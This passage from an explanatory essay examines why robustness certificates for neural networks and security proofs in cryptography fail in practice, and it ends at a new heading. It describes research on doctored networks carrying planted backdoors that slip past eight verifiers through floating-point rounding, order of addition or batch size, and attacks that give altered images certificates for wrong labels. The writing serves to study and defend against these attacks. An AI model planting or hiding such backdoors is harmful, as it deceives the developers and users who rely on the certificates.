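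Some verifiers allow for their own rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that this solves the wrong problem. The paper calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the result of the exact calculation, and practically sound if its bounds contain every result the deployed network could produce.

The sum above illustrates their distinction. Suppose a verifier uses intervals and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up whenever it cannot store a number exactly.

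1. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ first and then adds 1, no rounding is necessary. It reports that the result is exactly 1.
2. If it calculates 2⁵³ + 1 first, it has to round, and gets a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2. After subtracting 2⁵³, it reports a range from 0 to 2.

Both answers contain the exact result, 1, so the verifier is theoretically sound. But a deployed network that adds the numbers in the second order gets 0, which the first answer excludes. Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen with interval methods in general and with the more precise methods that record each unit as a formula.

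Checking every order is impractical because even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and a single unit in a network may add hundreds of numbers. Szász and colleagues also proved that simple rules, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, do not always give the lowest result. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

Researchers tested real verifiers on doctored versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. Each version behaves normally in some computing environments, with 98.11% accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 0.11% in others. The change depends on the number format in one type and on the order of addition in three others. The researchers ran those three types in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They then used eight verifiers, some in more than one configuration, to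 check each network on 100 pictures.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Environments where it appeared | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A number format other than the verifier's own | Every test in that format | 8 of 8 |
| Many orders of addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fewer orders | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Very few orders | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Batch size alone could trigger the hidden behaviour. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, one doctored network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images of digits at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one by one. A developer who tested it in batches would have seen no warning that it would fail in a product that handles one image at a time.

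The verifiers that failed included β-CROWN, whose method is a core part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, and DeepPoly and DeepZ, which their designers describe as sound under floating-point arithmetic. Such a description therefore doesn't establish that a certificate applies to the deployed network. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because those verifiers happened to use wider intervals or a different order.

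These networks were sabotaged, and the most elusive one never misbehaved in any environment that the researchers tried. The experiment is not evidence that an honestly trained network will fail on a new chip. It matters most when a developer buys a network, because the network may contain a planted backdoor that can change the label within the radius. Only a practically sound verifier is certain to withhold a certificate in that case, and none of the eight verifiers was practically sound.

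### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding also causes problems when nobody is deliberately exploiting it. While preparing the results of the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the same image produced slightly different scores on different hardware.

The organisers responded by publishing two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it worked exactly in their own environment, and the other allowed an error of up to one millionth. Wu (2025) noted in a message to the participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that the choice affected the ranking only by swapping the tools in fifth and sixth place. It had more effect on the number of incorrect verdicts, which rose from 7 to 58 across all tools except SobolBox, which does not claim to be sound.

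Ladner and colleagues explain in the 2026 report that allowing an error changes the question. One tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a violation of the relaxed one, so the higher figure does not mean that those tools issued 51 more false proofs. In 2026 the organisers therefore fixed the versions of the software that checks counterexamples and allowed no error in the input. If the network's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample kept its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalize tools that had proved the property. They concede that no answer holds for every implementation in such borderline cases.

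### Remedies and their costs

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help unless the deployed network also used exact arithmetic, which would be far too slow for most purposes. The proof applies to the deployed network only if the verifier and the network follow the same arithmetic rules.

One way to achieve this is to change the network. Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so a sum is the same in any order, provided the total is not too large to store. Jia and Rinard, and Szász and colleagues, both mention such networks as a solution. The developer has to convert the network and certify the converted version, and coarser numbers may make it less accurate. Conversion also does not make a network robust. The road-sign networks in the 2026 competition already use very coarse numbers, and they did badly.

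Another option is to verify the deployed build, the exact combination of network, software and hardware in the product. Szász and colleagues show that interval methods are practically sound if they follow the same order of operations, number format and rounding rules as the product. This works only if the product always calculates in the same order, so the developer may have to give up some of the speed gained by letting the processor choose the order. The certificate also covers only that build. A new chip, a library update or a different batch size could invalidate it, and the developer would have to run the verifier again.

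A verifier can instead overestimate the effect of rounding and widen its bounds to match, though it will then issue fewer certificates. Some verifiers already do this for simple ways of multiplying and adding, but Jia and Rinard noted that nobody had studied how well it works for the faster methods that many networks use.

Randomized smoothing avoids part of the problem, because its votes include any rounding. But they include only the rounding on the machine that ran the test, so a developer who collects votes on a server cannot assume that the chip in a car will produce the same votes. The formula for the radius also assumes perfect Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

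### Comparing the idealizations

Exact arithmetic is much closer to reality than a random oracle is. A developer can measure the effect of rounding by running the same pictures through the network in a more precise format, or on another machine, and comparing the scores. If the verifier proves margins thousands of times larger than any difference rounding could cause, the idealization is harmless for those pictures. Most tools report only whether they proved the property, so a reviewer who wants to check this has to ask for the margins. The doctored network behaved normally in all eight environments, so measurements on a few machines are not enough for a network from an untrusted supplier.

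No comparable measurement shows how close a hash function such as SHA-3 is to a random oracle, and every real function fails the standard that Canetti and colleagues set. Green mentions hash functions that make Fiat–Shamir secure for certain protocols without a random oracle, but knows of no way to do this for systems that prove statements about arbitrary programs.

Cryptographers can tolerate a gap they cannot measure because they all rely on a few standard hash functions, which experts have attacked in public for years. A newly trained network has no such history, and its developer has to check the arithmetic of each new build.

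## Why were systems with security proofs broken?

Researchers have broken many systems that had published security proofs. Some of the proofs contained mathematical errors. Others were correct, but people used a slightly different system from the one in the proof, or the attacker did something that the theorem did not cover. A more reliable verifier would protect robustness certificates only against mathematical errors.

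### A wrong proof: OCB2

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and lets the recipient detect any change to it. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof. It was almost as fast as methods that provide only secrecy, and in 2009 it became part of an international standard.

OCB2 uses a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time with a secret key. The theorem implied that, if the cipher was secure, an attacker would have a negligible chance of success until the data encrypted with one key approached 2⁶⁴ blocks, or about 300 exabytes.

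In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu were studying OCB2's security proof for educational purposes when they noticed a small gap. They believed the design was secure and tried several times to repair the proof, but found an attack instead. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker could forge messages after seeing OCB2 encrypt a single message whose contents the attacker mostly knew. The basic forgery always succeeded, whichever block cipher OCB2 used, and took almost no computation. Two weeks later Bertram Poettering announced that secrecy failed too, and three days after that Tetsu Iwata announced a way to recover whole messages.

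The gap in OCB2's security proof was in how two results fitted together. OCB2 combines each block with a secret mask before the cipher scrambles it. For most blocks it applies the mask again afterwards, but for a few it does not. Rogaway had proved this component secure on condition that the same input is never processed both with and without the second masking. The proof for OCB2 as a whole relied on that result, but OCB2 can violate the condition when it decrypts a forged message. The condition was in the 2004 paper, and nobody noticed the violation for fourteen years. Two other researchers published a second security argument in 2013, which they now accept needs to be re-examined.

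A repair adds one operation per message, which takes very little computation, but the repaired version does not work with existing OCB2 software. The committee responsible for the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced in January 2019 that people should stop using OCB2, and ISO/IEC (2020) left it out of the edition published the next year. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he noted that Rogaway had recommended a successor, OCB3, for years and that OCB3 seemed safe.

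A scheme can be secure even if its published proof is wrong. Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a widely adopted way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, in 1994, and the gap in its proof went unnoticed until Victor Shoup found it in 2001. Other cryptographers soon found a valid proof for OAEP with RSA, so users did not have to abandon it.

Koblitz and Menezes give the outcome for ten schemes in whose proofs Mridul Nandi and various co-authors found errors:

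| What happened after the error came to light | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Someone repaired or replaced the proof of the original claim | 4 |
| Someone proved a weaker bound | 1 |
| The designers repaired the proof with a stronger requirement that no practical component is known to meet | 1 |
| New attacks showed that the claimed bound was false | 2 |
| The scheme turned out to be completely insecure | 2 |

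Ten schemes that one group of researchers chose to examine suggest that an error in a security proof leaves open whether the scheme is secure, though they are not a representative sample. Koblitz and Menezes advise people to assume that the scheme is insecure until someone settles the question.

### A detail missing from the model: TLS

For many years TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, commonly used cipher block chaining (CBC), which mixes each block of a message with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The sender has to add padding to fill the last block and choose a starting value to mix with the first.

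TLS attached a tag to each message to detect tampering, then encrypted both with CBC. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that this combination keeps messages secret and detects tampering, and wrote in the abstract that current implementations using it were safe. His proof left out padding and assumed a new random starting value for every packet. But TLS 1.0, the version then in use, padded messages and took each starting value from the end of the previous packet.

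Attackers eventually exploited both differences. In 2003 Brice Canvel and three colleagues showed that a recipient could leak part of a message by revealing whether it had rejected altered data for bad padding or for a bad tag. Even the recipient's response time could reveal the reason. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo presented BEAST, an attack that exploited the starting values.

In 2006 the designers of TLS 1.1 responded to the padding attack by making the two kinds of rejection take nearly the same time, and they thought the remaining difference was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton proved the revised encryption secure in a model where the recipient never reveals why it rejected a message. They warned that the proof might not apply if the recipient revealed the reason. Two years later Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan published an attack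 that used the remaining time difference.

Neither attack contradicted a theorem. Krawczyk's mistake was in his abstract, where he applied the result to software that his model did not describe. The 2011 paper was more careful and warned of the condition that the later attack exploited, but the warning did not protect anyone because the time difference remained in the software. Koblitz and Menezes describe the history as a cycle in which researchers proved a model secure, attackers used a detail that the model left out, and designers then changed both the protocol and the model. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, abandoned CBC.

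### A proof of a different protocol: Bluetooth

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key over the air by each sending the other a point on an elliptic curve. In the mode that Yehuda Lindell analysed in 2009, both devices then calculate a six-digit number from what they exchanged, and their owner confirms that the numbers match. The comparison should expose anyone who replaced the points in transit.

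Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this mode. He wrote that the work mattered because researchers had often found weaknesses in protocols of this kind that lacked proofs, sometimes many years after their release.

Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that, according to Koblitz and Menezes, worked on all Bluetooth implementations. An attacker between the two devices could tamper with the exchange without changing the numbers on the screens, and learned the secret key in 25% of attempts. Manufacturers were shipping several billion Bluetooth products a year.

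The attack was possible because real Bluetooth devices calculated the six digits from only the first coordinate of each point. Lindell treated each point as a single object in his proof, so the digits in his version depended on the whole point. There, the two screens would have matched during an attack only about one time in a million.

The protocol that Lindell proved secure was therefore better than the one in people's phones. If manufacturers had built the version in his paper, this attack would almost always have failed. Anyone could have found the difference by comparing the formula for the six digits in the proof with the one in the Bluetooth specification, which is much easier than reading the proof. Apparently nobody did, or nobody saw that the difference mattered.

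### Behaviour outside the proved property: Wi-Fi

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since 2004. Each connection begins with a handshake, in which the device and the router confirm that they share a secret and agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford University proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity.

In 2017, twelve years after the proof, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK. An attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. Both proved properties still held, because the attacker never learned the key and never impersonated anyone in the handshake. The proof did not cover when or how often a device should install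 the key. Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates.

In 2015, researchers found a similar problem in a protocol that Let's Encrypt had drafted but not yet deployed. Let's Encrypt issues the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The protocol relied on digital signatures, and an attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website by claiming someone else's signature. This is the trick from the lottery example, which the standard definition of forgery does not cover.

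Koblitz and Menezes recommend extra checks as a safety margin against attacks that nobody has modelled. For example, signers could include their public key in every message, which would have prevented the usual form of this attack. No security proof under the standard definition requires this step, so a designer who looks only at the proof has no reason to add it.

A designer may even remove a safeguard because it seems unnecessary for the proof. In 2005 Krawczyk published HMQV, a faster variant of the key-agreement method MQV, with a proof of its security. He left out a step in which each side checks the other's public key. MQV's designers had included it to stop a known attack. Menezes, one of those designers, showed in 2007 that the proof contained errors and that the same attack worked on some versions of HMQV.

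### A false assumption: blind signatures

A blind signature lets Alice sign a message without seeing it, like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. A bank can use blind signatures to issue digital coins that it cannot trace.

Claus Schnorr observed in 2001 that his blind signature scheme could withstand attackers who open many signing sessions at once only if a problem called ROS was hard. ROS concerns systems of linear equations with more equations than unknowns. Other researchers later used the assumption that ROS is hard, together with further assumptions, to prove the scheme secure when the signer finishes each signature before starting the next.

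In 2021 Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues found an efficient way to solve ROS when the system of equations is large enough. The scheme is therefore insecure if Alice has enough signatures in progress at once. At common key sizes about 256 is enough, a number a busy server could easily reach.

Newer assumptions have often failed faster and more completely. Koblitz and Menezes list eleven examples of doubtful or broken ones. One encryption scheme relied on a new problem about quadratic equations. Its designers claimed that two sets of parameters gave at least 80 bits of security, meaning an attack should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. Other researchers recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one set and 30 minutes for the other. In another case, an attack took a few seconds against parameters that were supposed to provide 128 bits of security.

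Koblitz and Menezes think researchers have little incentive to test such assumptions. Someone may spend months solving an obscure problem, only to hear that the scheme is still unbroken. Its supporters can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. Researchers have more reason to attack RSA, because anyone who learned to undo it quickly would break a large part of the world's security and become famous. A proof based on a new problem may be as rigorous as the one for Full Domain Hash, but there is much less evidence for its premise.

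### Errors around machine-checked code: libcrux

People wrote the proofs for OCB2, TLS and Bluetooth by hand, and others had to check them by reading. Some cryptographic software now comes with formal proofs, which a computer checks step by step. One of the best-known examples is libcrux, a library written by the company Cryspen.

No such proof covers a whole system. The verification boundary separates the parts that a proof covers from the parts trusted without one. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) studied this boundary in libcrux and in hpke-rs, another library that Cryspen maintains, and reported thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code and four were in the specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

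#### Bugs outside the boundary

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes several of the bugs in unverified code. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux could produce different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of computer. The cause was an unverified substitute for an instruction that some processors lack. In another case, a verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but the unverified code around it then crashed. The message counter in hpke-rs could also return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and expose their contents.

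Proofs about the core routines could not have prevented any of these bugs. The crash happened even though the verified routine did what it should have done.

#### Errors inside the boundary

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He agreed that verified libraries have bugs, and wrote that over a decade he had repeatedly seen them in unverified components while large verified components stayed free of them. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be very interested if someone did.

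Symbolic Software answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which described three errors in libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM, a post-quantum cryptography standard. Two were in the specification, the mathematical description the code is supposed to match. ML-KEM compresses numbers before sending them, and the recipient expands them again. Expanding zero should give zero, but at the strongest level of compression the specification gave 832, because its expansion formula used the rounding constant from the compression formula. The other specification error was a missing conversion step in the encryption formula.

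In both cases the running code was right and the specification was wrong. A real attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the errors, but the build was configured to accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The errors had been there since August 2024.

The third error was a false statement, inside a proof, that numbers from 0 to 4,095 always fit in a single bit. The build skipped this proof too, because it skipped slow ones by default, yet a status page in the project listed the module as fully verified. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported a fourth error, a wrong specification that made some proofs for the signature scheme ML-DSA unsound.

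The evidence mostly supports Bhargavan's claim about the code. None of the three ML-KEM errors gave users a wrong result, and a tester using the name bshastry ran about 10 million comparisons between libcrux's ML-KEM and other implementations without finding a disagreement. Bhargavan's account of the proofs is harder to defend. He wrote that Cryspen must reverify all the code before accepting any proposed change, but Symbolic Software searched the project's files and found no automated process that switched on the skipped proofs. A reviewer who relied on the status page would have credited libcrux with evidence that did not exist.

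A third library, Cryspen's TLS 1.3 implementation Bertie, raises the question of which property to prove. Researchers have formally studied its handshake. But according to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), the client never checks whether a server's certificate is genuine or belongs to the requested website, so an impostor could present a certificate it made itself. As with KRACK, the proved properties may all hold while the connection is insecure.

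#### The interests of the two sides

Both authors have money at stake. Bhargavan works for the company that develops libcrux and advises its customers. Nadim Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, which sells security audits and in May 2026 released a direct competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic Software's *hpke-ng* (2026) advertises that the library was faster in 43 of 62 comparisons.

They also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and used its fixes without credit, but a security advisory dated 12 February (Cryspen, 2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. This dispute is a good reason to be wary of each side's general conclusions, such as Kobeissi's charge of "verification theatre", but it doesn't affect the technical findings about the specification, which anyone can check with a little arithmetic.

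#### The record of HACL*

Firefox and Linux both use code from HACL*, an older verified library that Bhargavan helped create. The library contains about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. By Bhargavan's account, its developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. More often, users reported bugs in the unverified C, which makes up about 1% of the code.

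This is a good record, though it comes from one of the project's leaders, who gives no exact count. It also suggests that testers should look first at the code the proof doesn't cover. If a proof covers 99% of the code, the rest is small enough for people to inspect closely, provided they know which lines those are.

Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon's verified cryptographic library supports this. He found the same types of failure in both projects, but the projects differed in how well they documented the boundary and whether they regularly ran the proofs. Boston, Breese and colleagues word their claims for the Amazon library carefully in *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, naming two routines and stating that each is free of memory errors and gives the same output as its specification for the same input. Even a clear boundary can be somewhere other than where it appears, because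 translating code into the proof tool's language can itself lose security properties, as Kobeissi (2026) showed in *Verification Facade*.

### What the proofs prevented

Anyone who reads only about broken systems will underestimate proofs, because nobody publishes an attack or issues a warning when a proof stops a designer from making a mistake. Koblitz and Menezes also chose their examples to support a criticism. The OCB family gives a slightly fairer picture. Its three versions have the same lead designer and each has a proof, but the attacks on OCB2 do not work on the other two.

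Formal proofs about code prevent some kinds of bug that remain common elsewhere. Bhargavan explains that most bugs in cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL are memory errors, wrong results, or leaks through timing and similar side effects. Proofs can rule out the first two in the code they cover. Wrong results still occur in widely used software. For example, on 29 November 2026 RustSec, which tracks vulnerabilities in software written in Rust, listed an arithmetic bug in one version of a basic operation in the library curve25519-dalek.

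So much code stays outside the boundary because verifying it takes so much work. In slides for the OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan estimated that each verified component of TLS took PhD students many years, and that 90% of the time went on proving the absence of memory errors. Companies do pay for such work when the code matters enough. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) describes five years of projects by the firm Galois, including proofs about software that Amazon uses for TLS.

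Proofs can also improve a design before anyone uses it. Despite their criticisms, Koblitz and Menezes accept that an obstacle in a proof may point to a possible attack, and that changing the design to remove the obstacle can remove the weakness. Most proofs for earlier versions of TLS came after release, but researchers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 while its designers could still change them. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated tool to find an attack on a proposed feature for authenticating users, and the designers corrected it. Bhargavan and Kobeissi worked on the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for the protocol.

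In March 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that a TLS 1.3 client using a key shared in advance could be misled about whom it was talking to. Several teams had analysed this mode, by hand and with automated tools, but their models had not allowed for devices that use the same key as both client and server. The problem affects a much narrower set of users than the padding attacks did. Designing the protocol alongside proofs therefore seems to have helped, although TLS 1.3 also benefited from twenty years of experience with its predecessors.

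### The same causes in robustness certificates

Each cause has a counterpart for the road-sign reader, and some should be easier to detect than they were in cryptography. For example, a developer can confirm in minutes that the car has the certified file installed, whereas the difference between Lindell's protocol and real Bluetooth went unnoticed for nine years. Verifier bugs may be harder to detect, because nobody reads the proof for each picture.

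| Cause | Case in cryptography | Time until someone noticed | Counterpart for a robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proof | OCB2 | 14 years | A bug in the verifier produces a certificate for a network that is not robust |
| Detail missing from the model | TLS with CBC | 2 years for padding, 10 for starting values | The verifier assumes exact arithmetic, but the car's chip rounds its results |
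| Proof of a different system | Bluetooth pairing | 9 years | The developer certifies a smoothed classifier and installs the original network |
| Behaviour outside the proved property | WPA2 handshake | 12 years | An attacker puts a sticker on the sign, which changes the picture by far more than the certified radius |
| False assumption | Schnorr's blind signatures | 20 years | The developer assumes that the test photographs resemble what the car will see, but it drives in a country with different signs |
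| Errors around machine-checked code | libcrux | 18 months for the specification errors | The certificate covers the network, but a bug in the software that crops and resizes the camera's picture changes what the network receives |

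## Does a certified model resist real attackers?

A certificate protects a real system only if the model's original answer was right and attackers cannot move inputs beyond the certified radius. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that current research on certified robustness does not serve the security of real models and may harm it, for example by giving false confidence to users who don't follow the technical details.

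### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues describe a useless classifier that smoothing would certify at every input. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that such a classifier can also do well on a common benchmark score, the average certified radius. If a classifier always gives the same label, the developer can make this score as large as they like by drawing enough noisy copies of each picture.

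The example uses two labels, each correct for half the pictures, and noise with σ = 1. One classifier always gives the first label, and the other gets 90% of the votes right on every picture.

| Noisy copies per picture | Average radius, same label every time | Average radius, 90% of votes right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores best on average radius, although it is wrong about half the pictures. Its certified accuracy would show this immediately. But Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers that customized a model and claimed a record, and found that seven based the claim on average radius alone. They also found that training methods credited with raising this average did worse on hard pictures than simple training with noise. A face recognition system built this way could score well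 and still consistently fail to recognise certain people.

An attacker can also produce wrong answers that carry certificates. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered pictures by more than the certified radius while keeping the changes hard to see. The classifiers mislabelled the altered pictures and certified the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, at noise level σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for altered pictures and 0.47 for untouched ones. The result was less striking on ImageNet, where the averages at the same noise level were 0.38 for altered pictures and 0.61 for untouched ones.

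Ghiasi and colleagues also tested 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval methods for a limit of 8/255. On average, about 33% of the altered pictures received a certificate for a wrong label, while about 28% of the untouched pictures received one for the right label.

Later work needed smaller changes. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, by Vo, Haq and colleagues, includes an ImageNet example in which the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. A change of Euclidean length 4 gave it a wrong label with a radius of 1.23, whereas the 2020 attack had needed a change of about 13. In a user study, people picked the new attack's pictures as more natural than the older attack's in 58% to 74% of comparisons. The study compared altered pictures only with each other, so it does not establish that people would overlook the changes.

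Both groups of researchers acknowledge that no guarantee failed in these experiments. The original picture's certificate covered changes of up to 0.40, and the attacker's change was ten times larger. The altered picture's certificate was also true, because every picture within 1.23 of it gets the same wrong label. A large radius on an incoming picture is therefore not evidence that the picture is genuine.

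### Whether to keep certificates secret

Certificates may even help an attacker. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Et Tu Certifications* that an attack using certificates found minimal label-changing alterations 74% more often than comparable attacks, with a median size more than 10% smaller. The advantage was mainly in size, since on ImageNet the attack fooled the model on noticeably fewer pictures than a standard attack did. The attack did not break any certificates, because every change it found was outside the certified radius.

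The researchers conclude that developers should treat certificates, and the vote shares behind them, as highly confidential. But the reviewers of a safety case need to see that evidence. Secrecy also offers little protection against an attacker who has the network, because they can run a verifier on it. A developer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle should assume that attackers already know the certificates. The advice makes more sense when outsiders can only query the model. The developer could then give reviewers the certificates without attaching one to every public answer.

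### What a Euclidean radius covers

The choice of distance measure can make a guarantee sound much stronger than it is. Suppose a colour picture has n values, each between 0 and 1, and an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, c. The Euclidean length of the change is c × √n. A certificate with Euclidean radius r therefore covers such a change only if c is at most r/√n. The larger the picture, the less the same radius allows for each value:

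| Picture size | Values | Change to every value that a radius of 1 covers | In steps on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 0.0180 | 4.6 |
| 64 by 64 | 12,288 | 0.0090 | 2.3 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.66 |

ImageNet models commonly use images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a certified radius of 1 does not cover brightening the whole picture by a single step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. It also does not cover turning one black pixel white, which changes three values by 1 each and has a length of about 1.73. A radius of 1 is still a respectable result in this field, and the LipNeXt models improved on earlier Lipschitz models at that radius.

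The Euclidean radius would have to be about 12.2 to cover every change of up to eight steps per value. Randomized smoothing cannot get close to this at ordinary noise levels. With σ = 1, it can certify a radius of at most about 3.8, even when all 100,000 noisy copies agree.

Converting in the other direction weakens the guarantee just as much. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per value guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.031, because an attacker limited by Euclidean distance can put the entire change into one value. A developer who has certified a model under one measure has therefore shown very little about its robustness under the other, so a safety case should use the measure that fits the expected attack.

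### Why larger radii would not solve the problem

A larger certified radius helps only if every image within it should get the same label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a network that classifies handwritten digits and had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within this limit until many looked like different digits, then asked people to label them. The network's labels matched theirs for 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

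The certificates were correct, since the network's answer stayed the same, but that answer was now wrong because the digit had changed. The choice of limit matters a great deal. Changes made by hand altered what people saw in 88% of cases at a limit of 0.4, but in only 26% at 0.3.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of Euclidean length 19. A sticker that turns a 16-by-16-pixel patch from black to white makes a change of length about 28. A Euclidean certificate large enough to cover that sticker would therefore also cover the swap, and the model would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. The immediate problem is still that the radii are too small, since no current certificate for photographs comes near 28. But enlarging them enough to cover such stickers would force errors like this one, which limits what Euclidean certificates could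 ever achieve.

A better distance measure would have to place all pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had the measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example, and would no longer need the network.

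### Certificates for stickers and rotations

Researchers can instead certify one kind of change at a time. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixel values, but the angle alone describes the rotation, so a certificate can cover a range of angles. Pixel distance can't measure rewording, so certificates for text, such as the joint text-and-image certificates from Delattre and colleagues, need their own limits on what may change.

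Stickers are the most relevant case for the road-sign reader. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, certified networks that read German road signs against one square sticker that covers 2.4% of the picture. The sticker can be anywhere and have any colours. They used an existing method called PatchCleanser, which works as follows:

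1. The developer chooses 36 square masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides the sticker wherever it is.
2. The network labels the original picture with every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If all the labels are correct, the picture receives a certificate.
3. When the car sees the sign, the system applies each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, it accepts them, because one of the masks has hidden any sticker.
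4. If the answers disagree, the system tests each minority answer by adding a second mask in every position. It accepts an answer that never changes, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

For a certified picture, a wrong minority answer always fails the last test, because one of the second masks hides the sticker and restores the correct label. The correct answer always passes, because its first mask has already hidden the sticker.

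The method certified only 4.8% of the pictures when used with an ordinary network that was 99.2% accurate on unaltered signs. A mask large enough to hide a sticker can also hide the number on a speed limit sign, and then 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues retrained the network on masked signs, which raised the certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7% with the defence running.

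This guarantee is much closer to a real threat than a guarantee about small pixel changes is. It still would not cover the 2017 stop sign experiment, because that attack used several stickers. The test of the guarantee also used only digital stickers on 2,000 pictures and one training run per network.

The 60% figure comes from clean test pictures with known labels, but a car in use cannot detect whether the sign in front of it is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods cannot certify a picture whose sticker has fooled the underlying network. To certify an incoming picture, these methods require every masked version to get the same label as the unmasked one. The mask that hides the sticker restores the true label, so the labels no longer agree. The system may still return the right answer, but without a certificate.

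Zhou and colleagues designed a method that applies up to four masks and handles clean and altered pictures differently. On ImageNet, with stickers 16 pixels wide, it had a certified accuracy of 35.1% on altered pictures, while the best earlier masking method certified none. The proof assumes that every incoming picture is either clean or a clean picture with one sticker of the permitted size. As with the pixel-distance certificates, a user cannot tell from the certificate when an attacker has violated that assumption.

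### The case for small-change robustness

Mangal, Leino and colleagues gave the fullest defence of this research in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), two years before the position paper. Much like Carlini and colleagues, they argue that a model must at least resist small changes to its input before it is used where security matters. A model that changes its answer because of meaningless noise must be relying on something other than what people see in the picture.

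They also doubt that anyone can improve on pixel distances by formalizing "looks the same to a person". A developer could train a second network to judge whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Pixel distances are crude, but a verifier can reason about them exactly, and researchers have reused the same mathematics for rotations and other changes. Tramèr and colleagues criticized the same certificates, but their result about distance measures supports this part of the argument.

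Whether robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement depends on how much control attackers have. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the usual threat model is also too generous to attackers, because it lets them set every pixel, which someone tampering with a road sign cannot do. Physical attacks can still work. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. But most of the sign-hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on newer cars failed, probably because of how the cars store detected signs in memory, a protection that did not require certifying the networks. A network could fail every small-change test and still be hard to exploit from the roadside. The minimal-requirement argument is much stronger for a service that accepts uploaded image files, where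 the attacker controls every pixel.

### Whether certificates end the contest with attackers

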